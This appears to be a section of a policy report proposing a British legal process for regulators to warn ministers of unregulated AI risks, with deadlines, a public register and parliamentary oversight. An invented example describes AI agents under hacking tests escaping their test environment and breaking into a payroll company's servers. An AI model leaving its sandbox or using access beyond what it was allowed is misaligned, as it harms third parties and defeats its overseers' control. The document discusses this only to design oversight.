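| Indicator | Countries with relatively stable arrangements |
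|---|---|
| Monitoring risk signals | About two-thirds |
| Responding to incidents, recovering and reviewing what happened | About 40% |
| Notifying other countries, sharing cases and holding joint exercises | Fewer than 30% |
| Reporting incidents and sharing near misses | About a quarter |

More governments are prepared to watch for AI risks than to deal with an incident, and the 40% figure may be too high. A country can reach the second-highest tier with an emergency plan, an agreement between agencies and one exercise, even if it has never handled or reviewed a real incident.

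The researchers also checked whether officials had responded to AI incidents recorded in public databases. This is one of six facts behind the reporting indicator, and a country can reach the second-highest tier without it, so the figure of about a quarter does not show how many governments respond to incidents. The researchers count a missing public record as a "no", so a government that dealt with every incident privately would appear to have done nothing.

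None of the index's 130 detailed questions asks whether anyone has a right or duty to tell ministers that existing powers are inadequate. The closest asks whether a government has acted on audits of its own AI governance or use. A country could therefore reach the top tier on every indicator without any way to notify its government of a risk that existing regulation does not cover.

### Who would give notice, and what they would write

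Every part of a complete process could come from an existing arrangement. The version below illustrates how this might work in Britain. No government has adopted it, and Parliament could reasonably choose different numbers of days.

The AI Security Institute, the central risk function and every regulator that deals with AI would have a duty to give notice. The duty would apply when any one of them had reason to believe that AI posed a serious risk that no regulator could reduce to an acceptable level. This follows the coroners' model, in which the threshold is low and the official must give notice once it is met.

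Spreading the duty also helps when one of these bodies is part of the problem. Schwab and colleagues cite a security incident report that the AI Security Institute itself published on 4 August 2026. If one of the institute's own tests revealed a gap in the law, another body could give notice of it.

Companies would report incidents and near misses, as GovAI recommends, and the central risk function would read the reports together to look for gaps. In *Strengthening Resilience to AI Risk*, Janjeva, Mulani and colleagues (2023) similarly urged the British government to collect and analyse AI incidents systematically to reveal patterns of harm.

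A notice would have five fields.

| Field | What the notifying body must provide | Precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | What could happen, to whom and how badly | Coroners' reports |
| Evidence | The facts, how certain they are and what nobody knows yet | EU expert alerts |
| Powers tried | Which regulators it consulted, what they did and what they could not do | The Treasury's evidence test for the FPC |
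| Power missing | The remit, power, lead regulator, staff or threshold that would have to change | FPC recommendations to the Treasury |
| Urgency | How soon harm could occur, and which route the notice should take | The DNFSB's category for imminent or severe threats |

"Powers tried" would take the most work. It would prevent a regulator from passing a difficult problem to ministers before using the powers it already has. "Power missing" would help ministers work out who needs to act. The *Bank of England Act 1998* similarly names five kinds of order that the FPC can ask the Treasury to make.

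Like coroners and the EU's panel, the notifying body would not have to propose a remedy, though it could suggest one.

### Two routes and three answers

Most gaps in regulation develop over months, so ministers can take a few weeks to check the evidence and consult colleagues, but a small number will need a faster response.

| Step | Ordinary route | Urgent route | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft for comment | 14 days | None | The DNFSB, which skips the draft in an emergency |
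| Addressee | Cabinet minister responsible for AI | The same minister and the Prime Minister | The DNFSB, which then also writes to the President |
| Interim measures | None required | Within 72 hours | New York's deadline for developers |
| Reply | Within 56 days | Within 14 days | Coroners' reports; the EU's AI Office |
| Extension | Once, for up to 28 days, with public reasons | None | The DNFSB |
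| Challenge to a refusal | Within 28 days | Within 7 days | The DNFSB, though it has no deadline |
| Final decision | Within 28 days of the challenge | Within 7 days of the challenge | The Energy Secretary's second decision |

The minister responsible for AI would have to reply even if another department held the power to act. Otherwise, if a notice concerned a chatbot that gives medical advice, the technology and health departments could spend the 56 days passing the notice back and forth.

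The minister could accept the notice, accept it in part, or reject it with reasons. For each accepted part, the minister would have to name an official and set a date. Deciding to tolerate the risk would count as a rejection. If the law required consultation before a new rule, the minister could promise to begin it by a certain date without promising a particular result.

The notifying body could challenge a refusal once. It would have its own deadline for doing so, because the DNFSB took almost a year over this step. If the minister refused again, the reasons would go to Parliament and the formal exchange would end.

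### The register, the annex and the yearly report

The government would list each notice on a public register within seven days, and publish the notice and the reply together when the reply was due. If the minister missed the deadline, it would publish the notice alone. The central risk function would update the register every six months to show which promised actions were complete, on schedule or late.

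Besides the NTSB's database, another model is the dashboard of recommendations from the Grenfell Tower fire inquiry, which the British government has published since July 2025. According to *Grenfell Tower Inquiry Phase 2 recommendations* (2025), users can search it by recommendation, responsible organisation and type of response. A minister also promised the House of Lords quarterly progress updates until the government had carried out all the recommendations, as Parallel Parliament's *Grenfell Tower Inquiry* records. An AI register should omit the dashboard's category of acceptance "in principle", because it lets a minister agree with a proposal without promising to act on it.

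Dangerous details would go into a confidential annex. The notifying body would have to review whether they still need to be secret, as the FPC does with information it withholds. Once the FPC decides that secrecy is no longer justified, the *Bank of England Act 1998* requires the Bank to publish the information with the FPC's next meeting record.

These rules set no interval between reviews, and they allow the Bank to conceal that it has withheld anything. An AI process should correct both weaknesses. Every annex would have a review date no more than six months ahead, and the register would show that the annex existed. If revealing its existence could help an attacker, the notifying body would instead tell a parliamentary committee cleared to handle secret material.

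The central risk function would report to Parliament once a year, listing overdue replies, unkept promises and annexes that were still secret. The closest precedent is the DNFSB's annual report on unresolved safety problems. The function would also have to say whether any serious incident had fallen below a reporting threshold. Neither California nor the EU requires anyone to tell legislators this.

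Somebody in Parliament would need to read the report. According to Parallel Parliament's *Public Inquiries* (2025), a House of Lords committee recommended a joint select committee to monitor what happens to accepted recommendations from public inquiries and major inquests. The peers argued that this would use the strengths of the existing committee system. The same committee could also review AI notices, or Parliament could assign them to one of the committees that already follow AI.

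### An invented notice

Suppose this process became law at the start of 2027. An American developer is testing how well its agents can hack. It supplies no essential service in Britain, so the powers that ministers proposed in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill do not apply to it. The following timeline is invented, though Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all disclosed comparable breaches in 2026.

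| Date in 2027 | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 March | Agents leave the test environment and enter a British payroll company's servers |
| 4 March | The developer notices, stops the test, and tells the payroll company and the AI Security Institute |
| 22 March | The institute sends a draft notice to the government and regulators |
| 6 April | It sends the final notice, with a confidential annex on how the agents escaped |
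| 13 April | The notice's date, subject and addressee appear on the register |
| 1 June | The minister replies on the last day allowed, and the government publishes both documents |
| 22 June | The institute challenges the part that the minister refused |
| 20 July | The minister refuses again and gives Parliament the reasons |
| 6 October | The institute reviews the secrecy of the annex |
| 1 December | The central risk function checks progress |

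The institute fills in the five fields as follows:

- *Risk.* Agents under test could break into other organisations, including some that hold people's bank details.
- *Evidence.* The developer has shared three days of logs but refused to share earlier ones, so nobody outside the company knows whether there were warning signs.
- *Powers tried.* The data protection regulator found that no personal data had been taken. The police doubted that anyone had intended the break-in. No other regulator had authority over the developer.
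- *Power missing.* Developers have no duty to report an escape, and no official can inspect a test environment.
- *Urgency.* Ordinary, because the developer has stopped the test.

The minister accepts the need for a reporting duty, names an official and promises to open a consultation by 30 September. But the minister rejects inspections, arguing that developers already cooperate with the institute and might delay British releases if inspectors could arrive uninvited. In its challenge, the institute points out that this developer refused to share its earlier logs, but the minister is not persuaded.

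By October, the supplier of the testing software has fixed the flaw that let the agents out, so the institute publishes most of the annex. In December, the central risk function finds that the consultation opened a month late and marks the action accordingly.

The reply came 92 days after the breach, and at the end of the year developers still had no duty to report an escape. No notification process can make Parliament legislate quickly. But in July MPs could read a written disagreement between the government and its own experts about a specific power, and judge whether the minister's reasons were good enough. In the real events of 2026, they had to get such information through letters and hearings.

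The example also depends on the developer choosing to tell the institute on 4 March. If the developer had said nothing, the payroll company might have discovered the intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible, and the institute would have had nothing to put in a notice. The process can therefore work reliably only if developers have a duty to report.

Now suppose the developer had planned to restart the test the following week. The institute could have sent an urgent notice on 5 March. The minister would have had until 8 March to take interim measures and until 19 March to reply, but could only have asked the developer to wait, so the test might still have gone ahead. In 2025 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience proposed stronger powers for such a crisis, according to Burges Salmon's *Preparing for AI emergencies*. Ministers would be able to demand information from AI companies,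 direct what they do and, if necessary, restrict access to a model.

### Too many notices, or too few

Coroners issued 654 reports in 2025. If ministers received that many notices about AI, they would probably give most of them little attention.

The number of notices would depend mainly on how many bodies could give them. Ministers asked fourteen regulators for AI strategies in 2024. If those regulators, the AI Security Institute and the central risk function each sent three notices a year, the total would be 48. Several would probably describe the same gap. The central risk function could group these for a single reply while recording how many bodies had raised the problem, since repeated warnings help to show which gaps matter most.

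A legal duty might encourage regulators to send weak notices to avoid blame later. Requiring the chief executive to sign each notice would help, because few chief executives want their names on a public document that a minister can easily dismiss.

A regulator that wants a bigger budget also has a reason to find gaps. The Treasury guards against this with the evidence test in its *Remit and recommendations for the Financial Policy Committee*. The illustrative process would apply only the first part of that test to a notice, which is that existing powers must be inadequate. The government would consider effectiveness and cost when it designed a remedy, and it could give the new power to a different regulator or to none.

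So far, British regulators have tended to keep quiet about what they lack rather than push for more power. Ofcom's lack of power over misinformation that is legal and the equality regulator's shortage of money came up because MPs asked about them. A process designed mainly to restrain regulators that want more power would make the cautious ones even less likely to speak up.

### What a published notice gives away

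The annex should protect technical details, such as how an agent escaped. But a notice also reveals a weakness in the law. A careless developer could learn from the invented notice that nobody in Britain had the power to inspect its tests.

This danger is smaller than it first appears, because large developers employ lawyers who already know which regulators can inspect them. Legislators and the public are less likely to know. A legal gap should therefore normally be public even when the evidence for it is secret. An exception would make sense if an attacker could exploit the gap immediately and ministers could close it within weeks.

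Officials might also use the annex to hide something embarrassing. The FPC, not the Treasury, decides what to withhold from its records. The same principle would suit AI, with the notifying body deciding what goes into the annex. A minister could ask it to withhold more, but would have to give a reason in writing.

### Replies that commit to nothing

A minister who must answer within 56 days can still write that the government takes the matter seriously and will keep it under review. The British government has admitted that some previous governments responded to inquiry recommendations in a "piecemeal and opaque" way, according to Pinsent Masons, a law firm.

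Under the illustrative process, a reply without a named official and a date would count as a rejection and need reasons. The notifying body would also mark each reply as acceptable or unacceptable, as the NTSB does. These rules would make an evasive reply easy to recognise, but they could not make a minister care about the risk. The US Energy Department accepted every part of the DNFSB's revised recommendation without changing its opinion of its own rules, and a British minister could do the same.

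A new minister could also disown a predecessor's promises. The register would at least make that visible, because each promise would stay on it until the government completed the work or announced that it had dropped the promise.

### Criticising one's own ministers

The central risk function would have the hardest job in this process, because it would have to record ministers' missed deadlines and report them to Parliament while working in a department those ministers run. Its staff would depend on that department for promotion and funding.

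During the Covid-19 pandemic, Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed a way around this problem. In *Proposal for a New ‘Three Lines of Defence’ Approach to UK Risk* (2021), he adapted an arrangement that banks and other companies use to manage risk.

| Line | Who | Job |
|---|---|---|
| First | Eight small units inside departments, including one for AI | Manage extreme risks from day to day |
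| Second | A chief risk officer with a supporting office | Assign each risk to a minister and hold the minister to account for the response |
| Third | An independent institute with a staff of 13 | Audit the system and advise the chief risk officer |

The chief risk officer would be very senior and would ideally run a public body outside any department. Ord notes that chief risk officers in companies get much of their authority from reporting to both the chief executive and the chair of the board's risk committee. The government's officer would likewise report to both the Cabinet Secretary, Britain's most senior civil servant, and an oversight committee led by the head of the independent institute. Ord put the total cost at £8.26 million a year, about half of which would pay for the first improvements.

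The government's record before the pandemic supports the case for outside audit. A research paper that Ord includes in his proposal points out that the government, in its latest National Risk Register, had expected emerging infectious diseases to cause up to 100 deaths. No outside body had the job of checking whether departments' plans for such risks were adequate.

Ord's plan also shows what is wrong with the current AI arrangement. Britain's central AI risk function sits inside a department, like one of his first-line units, but it is supposed to look across the whole of government, a job Ord gives to the second line. Nobody does the third line's work. Ord wanted first-line units to be fully part of their departments, not extensions of the chief risk officer's office. The government could therefore leave the AI function where it is and give the register and the yearly report to a chief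 risk officer.

One problem with the proposal is that assigning responsibilities to ministers is normally the Prime Minister's job, so an officer who did it would need the Prime Minister's support. Ord recognised that the officer would need strong political backing, but a government that resented criticism could withdraw it. Another problem is that the powers he lists work mainly inside government, where the public would not see a minister ignore a warning. A law requiring ministers to reply publicly to warnings would make the officer less dependent on their goodwill.

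The institute could also lose its independence. Ord wanted it to be able to raise its own funds, which would protect it from ministers who disliked its findings. But many of the likely donors for AI work have invested in AI companies or campaigned for a particular policy. A fixed grant from Parliament would be safer. The institute should also publish its audits, as well as sending them to the chief risk officer.

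A post held by a single powerful officer would also be easy to neutralise by leaving it vacant, as the DNFSB's empty seats show. In the illustrative process, regulators and the AI Security Institute could still give notice during a vacancy, but nobody would be responsible for the register or the yearly report. The law should therefore name a deputy who takes over automatically whenever the post is empty.
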